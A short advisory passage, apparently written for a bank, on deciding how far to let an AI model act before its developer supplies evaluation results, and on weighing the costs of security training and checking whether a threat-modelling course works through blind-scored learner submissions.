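Before asking, the team should decide what it will do if the answer is no. For example, the bank could let the assistant draft replies but not send them until the developer supplies results for the version in use.

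The trainer's fee is probably a small part of the cost. If 20 people attend and a day of each person's time costs the bank $500, their time costs $10,000. A free course from a vendor would save the bank only the fee, so the bank can be choosy about what the day covers.

To find out whether the course has helped, the trainer could follow the TROOPERS course and have learners submit a threat model of their own and discuss it in an online session four to six weeks later. Someone who does not know which course each learner took could count how many threat models include a failure with no attacker and how many propose a step that needs no purchase. If learners from the independent course did no better than those from a vendor's free one, the bank would have little reason to keep paying for it.
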